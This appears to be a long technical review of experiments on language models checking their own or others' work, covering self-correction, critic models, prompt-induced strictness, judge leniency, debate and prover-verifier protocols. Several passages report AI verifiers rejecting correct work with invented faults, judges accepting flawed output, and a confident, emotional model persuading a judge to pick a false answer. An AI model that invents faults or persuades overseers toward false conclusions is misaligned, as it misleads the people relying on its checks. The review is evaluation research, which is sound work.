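The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* sorted conflicting papers by how fair their comparisons were. It called experiments that used the correct answers, including those for Reflexion, unrealistic, and those that started from needlessly poor first answers, such as Self-Refine's, unfair. Among the rest, it found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself on general tasks when the only feedback comes from prompting.

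The survey lists three exceptions. Self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside, for instance from running code, and when the model has had large-scale training for it. Prompting alone can also be enough for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, mainly those whose answers break into parts that are easier to check than the whole. A bug report may be such a case. The claim about the image library in the opening example breaks into smaller ones: the function copies without checking, nothing upstream checks either, and an attacker can reach the code.

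A larger benchmark study, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025), reported more favourable results for two published correction methods. It tested each method on sets of about 100 questions and averaged the results over several models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%, and Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions, raised it to 37.4%. Both methods gained between five and six points on the easier GSM8K. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy on all but one of six benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it fell from 86.5% to 67.6%.

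The models' first answers on GPQA scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing randomly among its four options. If the models saw the options, something was wrong with the first prompt, and part of the gain from self-correction may be the same artefact that inflated Self-Refine's original results.

Tie and colleagues also tracked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's right and wrong answers separately on three hard test sets. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did far worse in 2023. Models with more built-in reasoning gained less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most of the tests.

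### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are much better at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (February 2026) gave Tyen and colleagues' solutions to several of these models. OpenAI's o3 identified the first wrong step in 84% of cases, averaged over the five tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4 under the same kind of prompt. On word sorting, the version of a Qwen3 model that reasons at length scored 51% and the version of the same model that doesn't scored 3%, although the two were almost level on arithmetic.

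This result makes the claim in Tyen and colleagues' title outdated, at least for simple tasks. But PaLM 2 made the mistakes, so o3 was checking the work of an older and weaker model. A pipeline's refuter usually has to catch mistakes that an equally strong model accepted as correct.

When reasoning models review their own work unprompted, they rarely change their answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They found each point in the working where a model reached an answer, then checked whether later reflection changed it. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on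 hard ones.

Much of this confirmation was correct, since many first answers were right. But a refuter that behaved this way would pass nearly everything, so its *f* and *k* would both be low.

Explicit requests for a review produce more changes. Stav and colleagues tested five models with neutral instructions and no outside feedback. Self-correction improved the average result on every benchmark, but the models differed widely. The table covers the multiple-choice reasoning questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5's score barely changed. The last two columns show the published changes divided by the number of answers that were initially right or wrong.

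| Model | Right at first | Right after review | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 26.5% | 35% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 47.8% | 23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro abandoned about one in 29 of its right answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than one in three. Because the rate varies so much between models, a single figure for all language models would not help someone choose a refuter.

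The effect of self-correction depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. On logic puzzles with explicit conditions, where checking a solution is mechanical, self-correction removed 66% of the errors on average and made almost no correct answers wrong. Across the parts of the reasoning benchmark, the gain was larger where the answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Codenames, a word game with no uniquely correct move, is at the other extreme. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

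Accuracy can also rise even when a model abandons most of its right answers. On a set of expert-level exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, although it abandoned 77% of the few answers it had got right. Many of those were probably lucky guesses. A pipeline that used the same review to delete findings would have lost the right answers without gaining the new ones.

### Leading prompts

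Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the prompt's wording rather than from the model's judgement. "Find the problems with your answer" implies that there are some. The DeepMind team anticipated this, and the GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 results above came from a prompt that told the model to assume its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Two other neutral wordings made little difference. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell by about one percentage point.

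With stronger models, wording may account for more of the harm. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) traced lost right answers to a sentence telling the model that it had evaluated the case incorrectly. When the researchers left that sentence out and criticised only the reasoning, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 lost any right answers. The test had only 20 right answers per model, so the result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 14%.

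### Training a model to check itself

The survey's exception for training has the clearest support. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths. When the model was told that its answer might contain an error, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers.

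Training the model on examples of good corrections didn't solve this. In one variant, it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. In another, which added examples of right answers that needed no change, it stopped changing answers altogether, including wrong ones. The mistakes in the examples also came from an earlier version of the model, and learning to correct them didn't help it correct the mistakes it made after training.

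The researchers' method, SCoRe, instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results on its own attempts. The initial stage trains the model's second attempt while keeping its first close to the original model's. The next stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Without the bonus, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to answer well at once and then change nothing. On the maths problems, SCoRe improved the effect of self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of about 4.4.

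*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs, then training the model that writes the proofs to check its own work before submitting it. The developers also added meta-verification, which checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real. Without it, a verifier could learn to give bad proofs the low marks they deserve while inventing the reasons. In a refutation stage, invented faults lead to the rejection of true findings, so this kind of check directly targets *f*. The model did well on competition mathematics, but that result reflects the whole system and doesn't isolate the verifier's error rates.

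### From revised answers to a filter

Most of these experiments measure revised answers, but the changes give some information about the verdicts behind them. If a question has one right answer, the share of right answers lost is a rough estimate of *f*. The share of wrong answers corrected is only a lower limit on *k*, because a model that swaps one wrong answer for another has also rejected a false candidate. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 25% of its wrong answers on the reasoning questions, so its *k* could be anything from 25% to 100%.

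A few studies recorded the verdicts themselves. Stechly and colleagues did so for GPT-4. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) covered eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on maths, science and common-sense questions, and averaged the results over several rounds of review. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. Those agents could run tests, so their checks were not purely intrinsic. The table shows how each set of verdicts would filter 100 candidates, of which 30 are true.

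| Verdicts | *k* | *f* | True findings kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Game of 24 | 90% | 21% | 23.8 | 77% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 81% | 15% | 25.4 | 66% |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | 93% | 96% | 1.3 | 22% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 97% | 0.9 | 71% |
| Eight open models | 68% | 33% | 20.1 | 47% |
| Ten command-line agents | 61% | 10% | 27.1 | 50% |

In Game of 24, GPT-4's verdicts made the self-correction loop worse, but the same kind of verdict would have worked well as a filter. This is probably partly because the loop repeats the check. GPT-4 accepted about one in ten wrong answers, and a loop that keeps producing wrong answers gives it up to 15 chances to accept one, while a filter judges each candidate once. So a failed self-correction experiment doesn't imply that a refutation stage would fail.

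Graph colouring is the only case in the table where the filter lowers precision, because GPT-4 rejected correct colourings slightly more often than wrong ones. The 71% for Mystery Blocksworld is almost meaningless because it rests on five accepted plans.

Samanta and colleagues also took nine verdicts on each answer. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised *k* from 68% to about 88% and lowered *f* from 33% to about 14%. The measured values were only 70% and 30%, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes when asked again.

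One of their safeguards could carry over to a refutation stage: restoring the original answer when the model judged an answer wrong but couldn't identify a faulty step. Of the runs that ended this way, 51% had changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 2% had changed a wrong answer to a right one. Restoring the original answer in these runs, and in runs that hit the limit on rounds, was enough to make self-correction helpful overall. Requiring a refuter to name a specific fault before it rejects a claim might prevent some false rejections for the same reason.

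Of these, the command-line agents are the closest to a working pipeline in late 2026. They checked their work in more than 99% of cases, and when they reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. But they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct.

The eight open models and the command-line agents were checking their own work, which may make *k* look worse than it would for a separate refuter. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that six models all accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The leniency may also come partly from a low threshold for accepting answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the model in the main experiment could tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well but leaned strongly towards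 accepting both. None of these models was told to disprove anything, so the figures measure judging rather than refutation.

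## Experiments on how critical prompts change verdicts

Telling a model to look for faults may improve its discrimination, or it may only lower its threshold, which would raise both *f* and *k*.

OpenAI faced this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. Contractors created training data by inserting bugs into code and writing criticism as if they were reviewers who had caught them. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. The system wrote many critiques of each program and picked one using a score that included a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones, so setting it meant deciding how many imaginary bugs to accept for each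 extra real one.

### The same programs under three prompts

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how much the prompt alone can change. They took more than 700 Python tasks from three benchmarks and paired each task with a correct program and a buggy one. HumanEval supplied 164 tasks, QuixBugs (small algorithms with known defects) supplied 40, and MBPP, a set of short exercises, supplied the rest. Five models read each requirement and program, without running anything, and said whether the program met the requirement. There were three prompts:

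- *direct*, which asks only for a yes or no
- *direct + explain*, which asks for a verdict and then a short reason
- *full*, which asks for a verdict and, if it is "no", an explanation and a corrected program

None of the prompts told the model to assume the program was wrong, although the full prompt may hint at it by requiring extra steps only after a "no". The candidate here is the claim that a program meets its requirement, so rejecting a correct program is a false kill.

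The verdicts of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, changed the most. On HumanEval, it rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs with the direct prompt and 120 with the full one. The table shows how many of the 164 correct and 164 buggy programs it accepted.

| Prompt | Correct programs accepted | Buggy programs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 121 | 4 | 96.8% | 73.8% |
| Direct + explain | 68 | 0 | 100% | 41.5% |
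| Full | 44 | 0 | 100% | 26.8% |

Switching from the direct prompt to the full one removed four buggy programs and 77 correct ones. This trade is worthwhile only if accepting a buggy program is at least 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The request for a fix removed another 24 correct programs when there were no buggy ones left to remove.

Even the gain in precision is uncertain. If the two prompts were equally likely to let a buggy program through, a split of four to none would still occur about one time in eight. Accepting none of 164 buggy programs is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. The direct prompt multiplied the odds that an accepted program was correct by about 30, and the full prompt's multiplier could be as low as 15. The result is clearer on the larger MBPP set, where GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the direct prompt and none with the full prompt,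 which required it to explain itself. The full prompt also increased its rejections of correct programs from 184 to 451.

The next table gives *d′* and *c* for the HumanEval results, with a standard correction that prevents infinite scores when a count is zero. Each cell shows the score for the direct prompt, then the score for the full one.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | *d′* | *c* |
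|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 → 120 | 4 → 0 | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 → 59 | 4 → 1 | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42 → 56 | 14 → 9 | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 59 → 80 | 11 → 8 | 1.84 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 → 138 | 28 → 10 | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |

All five models became stricter. Only Claude's discrimination rose, and by an amount that a couple of programs could account for.

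Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, started with the same error counts as GPT-4o but changed much less. Its precision rose from 96.8% to 99.1% and its recall fell from 74% to 64%. It did worse on MBPP, where it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs even with the direct prompt and 62.3% with the full one. Some of those rejections may be defensible because, as Jin and Chen point out, a benchmark's official solution can reflect just one of several reasonable readings of the requirement.

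There were exceptions. Asking for an explanation without a fix made Mistral more lenient on HumanEval, where it rejected fewer correct programs (31% instead of 36%) and accepted more buggy ones (15% instead of 7%). The same prompt slightly lowered both of Gemini's error rates. On QuixBugs, the full prompt led Llama to accept 9 correct programs and 12 buggy ones, for a precision of 43%, below the 50% it would have got by accepting every program.

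The smaller effects also differ between the paper's two sets of results for the full prompt. In the second set, which serves as the baseline for a later experiment, Gemini rejected 25% of correct HumanEval programs, compared with 34% in the first set. That is no more than it rejected with the direct prompt. Claude rejected 46%, compared with 36% in the first set. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (71%, compared with 73%), so its large shift between prompts is much more reliable than Gemini's small one.

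### The reasons for rejecting working code

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main reason. In 48%, the reason was that the program's logic was supposedly wrong or incomplete, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% on a supposed boundary error (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

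Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, which also checked the explanations for consistency, contradicted itself 61 times. In 93% of those cases, it rejected a program and then described it as correct. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, mostly by accepting a program and then listing its defects. Both longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it.

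Correct rejections often had wrong reasons too. When a model rejected a buggy program, it nearly always described the symptom correctly but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. This weakens the case for requiring a refuter to name a specific fault before it rejects a claim, a safeguard that Samanta and colleagues' results seemed to favour. Models can name faults easily, so the requirement helps only if something checks those faults. Jin and Chen's remedy does this by running the model's proposed fix.

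*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tried to solve the problem by replacing the request for a fix with a comparison. The model summarised what the program should do, then what it actually does, and compared the two point by point. On HumanEval, GPT-4o recognised 85% of correct programs this way, compared with 52% under the paper's own direct prompt. Another prompt, which had the model list the program's obligations and check each one, raised the HumanEval figure to 72% but lowered the MBPP figure from 64% to 48%. The paper tested no buggy programs, so the comparison prompt may have improved GPT-4o's judgement or merely made it more lenient.

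These findings apply most directly to a pipeline that tries to refute answers or patches. The opposite may hold for one that tries to refute bug reports, since the models' typical mistake was wrongly concluding that a bug existed.

### Other things that move the threshold

Besides its instructions, a refuter may see an account of how the finding was made and, if it works through a list in one session, its own earlier verdicts. Two signal-detection studies from 2026 kept the candidate finding the same and varied this surrounding text.

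The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues (September 2026) varied the account. Each of its 19 tasks had several requirements, such as price, food and service, and the auditors could read short excerpts from real customer reviews. For every bad recommendation, one of the reviews revealed the broken requirement. Each recommendation arrived with one of four accounts:

- no account at all
- a four-step summary
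- a walk through each requirement
- a longer walk that also claimed to have double-checked one requirement, which for a bad recommendation was the one it broke

The accounts came from templates, so they added no evidence. The auditors caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level, even when the accounts were confident. Three of the five models made most of the extra rejections of good recommendations. The table shows the share of good recommendations rejected with no account and with the longest account. In half the trials, each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

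| Auditor | Reviews without labels | Reviews with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 26% → 37% and 22% → 30% | no clear change |

Without labels, even the Opus models' increases were small enough to be due to chance. Length doesn't seem to explain the effect in the other three, because false rejections levelled off between the third account and the longer fourth one. Claims of having verified something appear to matter more.

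The auditors' stated reasons suggest how this happens. Without labels, about 60% of false rejections included the complaint that the auditor couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated this complaint. About half of the remaining false rejections cited an actual but mistaken objection. In most of the others, the auditor treated a requirement as unmet because no review positively confirmed it.

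A confidence cut-off would not have recovered the good recommendations that Qwen rejected, because its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected one and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence, by contrast, was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected one.

Detection was almost perfect throughout, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement in discrimination. It also didn't measure whether a detailed account helps or misleads the auditor when errors are hard to find. Both steady models come from Anthropic, so the results can't show whether size, training or something else made them steady.

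*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, August 2026) varied what models had done earlier in a session. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B, checked step-by-step maths solutions that human annotators had already marked as correct or faulty. In the main condition, the session contained a finished exchange in which the model had checked a solution to a different problem and then responded to a request for repair. The control was an exchange of the same length that involved no checking. The current task had the same text in both conditions.

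The earlier repair exchange made the models more lenient. Every model rejected fewer correct solutions with all five wordings of the instruction, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the change was statistically clear in 13. No combination showed a statistically clear change in *d′*, though the test for it was only half as sensitive.

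Leniency helped here because these models had been far too strict. Without any earlier exchange, Ministral rejected 69% of the correct solutions. One of the researchers reread 50 of those rejections and judged 41 wrong, eight defensible on a strict reading and one probably a labelling error. With the repair exchange, Ministral's *f* fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its *k* from 96.9% to 95.7%. On a list of 100 candidates, 30 of them true, it would keep 11.2 true findings instead of 9.3, but precision would drop from 81% to 79%.

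This result concerns completed repairs, while Jin and Chen's concerns requested ones, so the two may not conflict even though one looks like the reverse of the other. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested requests separately by changing one sentence in the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B rejected about three percentage points more correct solutions when told it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it had to carry out the repair regardless. If the model had been avoiding work, it would have rejected fewer. Every stated repair duty that clearly changed the Qwen models' *d′* lowered it. This supports Jin and Chen's finding that asking for fixes makes a reviewer stricter without making it better, although the three-point effect is much smaller than GPT-4o's 47 points.

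Blunt instructions had unpredictable effects, so a phrase that tunes one refuter may do nothing to another. The most forceful strictness prompt raised Qwen3.6-35B's false rejections by 12 points, while the most forceful leniency prompt lowered them by an insignificant two points. On Ministral, the leniency prompt lowered false rejections by 14 points. Two Gemma 4 models hardly responded to either instruction, and in one of them the repair exchange slightly increased false rejections.

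Reasoning had a larger effect than the repair exchange. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, their false rejections fell from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6% each. The repair exchange still made them more lenient, by a little over one point.

### Judges that accept too much

In other experiments, judges reject hardly anything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

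A refuter with those rates (*k* = 25%, *f* = 4%) would raise precision from 30% to only about 35%. Its accuracy on the students' programs would still look high, because a judge that approved everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the 14 models, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments and 16.2% of the valid ones, which would raise precision from 30% to 44%.

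Jain and colleagues propose a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment once a set number of judges object, even if most approve. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid comments. A veto by any four caught 31% and still kept 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues chose four using the human labels, so a team copying the method needs some labelled findings first.

The veto did well at the researchers' main task, estimating what share of each model's comments was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. It is much weaker as a filter, letting through 69% of the invalid comments. All 14 judges approved about a quarter of them, and no voting rule can catch those. Rejecting every comment that drew even one objection would keep only about 58% of the valid ones. The researchers' other remedy, a statistical correction for each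 judge's leniency, reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. But it corrects the estimated total without identifying which comments are invalid, so it can't be used to remove them from a report.

The set-up may explain part of this leniency. The prompt's worked example marks a comment as valid, and every program was faulty, so a comment that claimed a fault was at least plausible. The results also fit the tendency that Jin and Chen found, since a model that too readily judges code faulty will also endorse a wrong criticism of a broken program. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is right, a refuter of bug reports needs a prompt that counteracts this tendency.

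### What decides the direction

A judge often finds neither a clear flaw in a candidate nor clear confirmation of it, and then needs a default verdict. Accepting whatever it can't fault lets through false candidates that are well made, while rejecting whatever it can't confirm loses true candidates whose evidence is missing or hard to follow. Prompts, surrounding text and training can all change the default, and how often the judge has to use it depends on the candidates.

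The survey *Checking the Checkers* reaches a compatible conclusion from 58 studies. Whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a fixed program or a language model. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually in an unexpected notation, format or language. Test suites mostly err by accepting incorrect code, since they try only some of the possible inputs. But when language models wrote tests for repaired code, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

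According to the same survey, language models that judge answers tend to accept them. On average, GPT-4o accepted 15% and Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of wrong answers that consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

One verifier in the survey, working without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A better finding model may therefore give the refuter fewer false findings, but each one may be harder to catch. Difficult true findings are at particular risk of being wrongly rejected.

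Verdicts also depend on which model is the judge, even among recent models. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges marked the same statements about office documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts, rating scales and models, and found that the model was the largest source of disagreement between judges.

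In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error on realistic work. AI agents produced spreadsheets and presentations for 24 investment-banking tasks, and bankers judged whether the results met each of 2,464 criteria. The researchers' verifier, Gandalf, then made the same judgments by opening the files and running its own checks. The table shows how the verdicts changed with the model that ran Gandalf, where the candidate is the claim "this criterion is met".

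| Model running Gandalf | *k* | *f* | Precision of accepted criteria | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 10% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 97% | 16% | 98% | 84% |

Without a filter, precision would have been 66%. The paper's main score, F1, combines the share of unmet criteria a verifier catches with the share of its objections that are right. F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, a difference that was not statistically significant. But GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly rejected more than twice as many met criteria as Gemini 3 Flash and wrongly accepted about a fifth as many unmet ones.

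Access to evidence also affected which way the verdicts went. On a second set of tasks, involving calendars, messages and bookings, Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with Archipelago, a verifier that reads a text snapshot of the files. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. Archipelago rejected half of the criteria that the agents had met, while Gandalf, which could look up whether a message had been sent, rejected 4%. A snapshot may not show that a message was sent, and Archipelago seems to have treated the missing evidence as failure.

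Written guidance produced the smallest shift. Giving Gandalf a page of banking conventions and inspection rules raised the share of criteria it declared unmet by 2.2 percentage points. It caught more real failures but also raised more false objections, and F1 did not measurably improve. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol raised the share declared unmet by about 10 points. A team that upgrades the model behind its refuter should therefore measure *k* and *f* again, even if the prompt stays the same.

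## Experiments with devil's advocates, debate and compulsory challenges

A harsher prompt mostly makes a single reviewer stricter. Another approach is to build disagreement into the process by assigning one model to argue the opposing side, having several models debate, or barring the reviewer from approving anything until it has raised an objection.

Committees used devil's advocates long before language models existed. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured plan, whatever their own opinion of it. In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice with no built-in opposition. In a paper on how groups decide in person and by computer, Valacich and Schwenk describe the same advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan.

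The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could replace real disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues found that a group member who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than members playing devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) calls role-played disagreement "pretend dissent" and argues that people like it because it promises the benefits of dissent without the conflict.

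These experiments measured the quality of decisions and ideas, not how many false claims a dissenter caught or how many true ones the group dropped, so they provide no estimate of *k* or *f*. They do raise a doubt about refuters, because a refuter always dissents on instruction, whereas a judge is closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter.

### How model systems build in an opponent

An ordinary self-refutation stage has an assigned opponent and no defender. In a two-sided debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. In a prosecutor-and-defence design, one model argues that a single candidate finding is false, another argues that it is true, and a third decides. The defence is meant to protect true findings, so in principle it should lower *f*.

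"Debate" also has a looser meaning, in which several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, and the majority answer wins. No model is required to oppose another. Yilun Du and colleagues tried this in 2023 with copies of a single model and reported better results in arithmetic and strategic reasoning. But the DeepMind team that tested self-correction the same year found that, on GSM8K, a plain vote among the same number of independent answers beat the debate.

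Arguing for a side also rewards persuasion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes an experiment by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna in which one model calmly stated a true answer and another defended a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. In a refutation stage, the same weakness would let a persuasive refuter get a true finding rejected.

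### Debates that lower accuracy

Wynn and colleagues tested the looser kind of debate with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Groups of three answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, then had two rounds of discussion. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They compared each group's majority answers before and after discussion, so any difference came from the discussion. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of their ten groups. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

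| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
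| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Discussion lowered the score of all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are no larger than the margin of error, but the losses of seven or eight points in the group of two Llamas and one Mistral are harder to attribute to chance. Mistral was by far the weakest model, and adding it to a group of stronger ones usually made discussion harmful.

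The losses arose because, across the debates, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other model in the group agreed with it, and models became less resistant to changing their answers in the second round. The prompt may have encouraged them to switch, because it offered the other models' reasoning "as additional advice" and asked for an updated answer.

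Wynn and colleagues then tried to discourage conformity by telling the models they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This didn't clearly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and none was instructed to refute anything. The result still matters for a common design in which the model that produced a finding reads the refuter's objection and may withdraw the finding. If the pipeline discards withdrawn findings, it can lose a true one because the model accepted a bad argument.

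### A challenge before every acceptance

The closest published test of a compulsory attack is prover-verifier deliberation, from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*. It borrows its structure from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful prover has to convince a sceptical verifier. The mathematical guarantees don't carry over to language models, so the researchers measured what happened. One attempt works as follows:

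1. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question. It supports the answer with a one-sentence statement, three to five claims that can each be checked separately, and a short explanation.
2. The verifier reads this, but not the prover's private reasoning, and accepts, rejects or challenges the answer.
3. A challenge goes to the least convincing claim. The prover defends that claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
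4. If the verifier reaches its limit of 12 turns without accepting, the attempt counts as a rejection.
5. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

The last rule makes the procedure a filter. The prover may revise its answer under questioning, but an answer that changes stays out of the report, even if the new version satisfies the verifier.

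In one published exchange, a prover and a verifier discussed how to design a quick diagnostic kit for a retrovirus, whose genes consist of RNA. The prover chose the option that sequences a DNA copy of the virus, claiming that RNA has to be copied into DNA before sequencing. The verifier objected that some modern machines read RNA directly. The prover conceded this but replied that copying was still the standard, validated method for clinical kits, and the verifier accepted the answer, which was correct. A refuter that rejected answers at the first valid objection would have discarded it.

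Sedoc and colleagues tested the protocol with both an optional and a compulsory challenge on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. With the optional challenge, the system reported 77% of its answers, and 84.2% of those were right. With the compulsory challenge, it reported 65%, and 89.9% of those were right.

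The compulsory version reported 11 fewer wrong answers (13 instead of 24) but also 12 fewer right ones (116 instead of 128). That trade is worthwhile only if reporting a wrong answer is at least slightly worse than withholding a right one. The compulsory version also needed about six model calls per question instead of about three.

The next table gives *k* and *f* for all the main GPQA set-ups, calculated from the published percentages by treating each withheld answer as a kill. Under "Precision", it compares the share of all the prover's final answers that were right with the share of reported answers that were right.

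| Prover and verifier | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | *k* | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, challenge optional | 24 of 152 | 22 of 46 | 48% | 16% | 76.8% → 84.2% |
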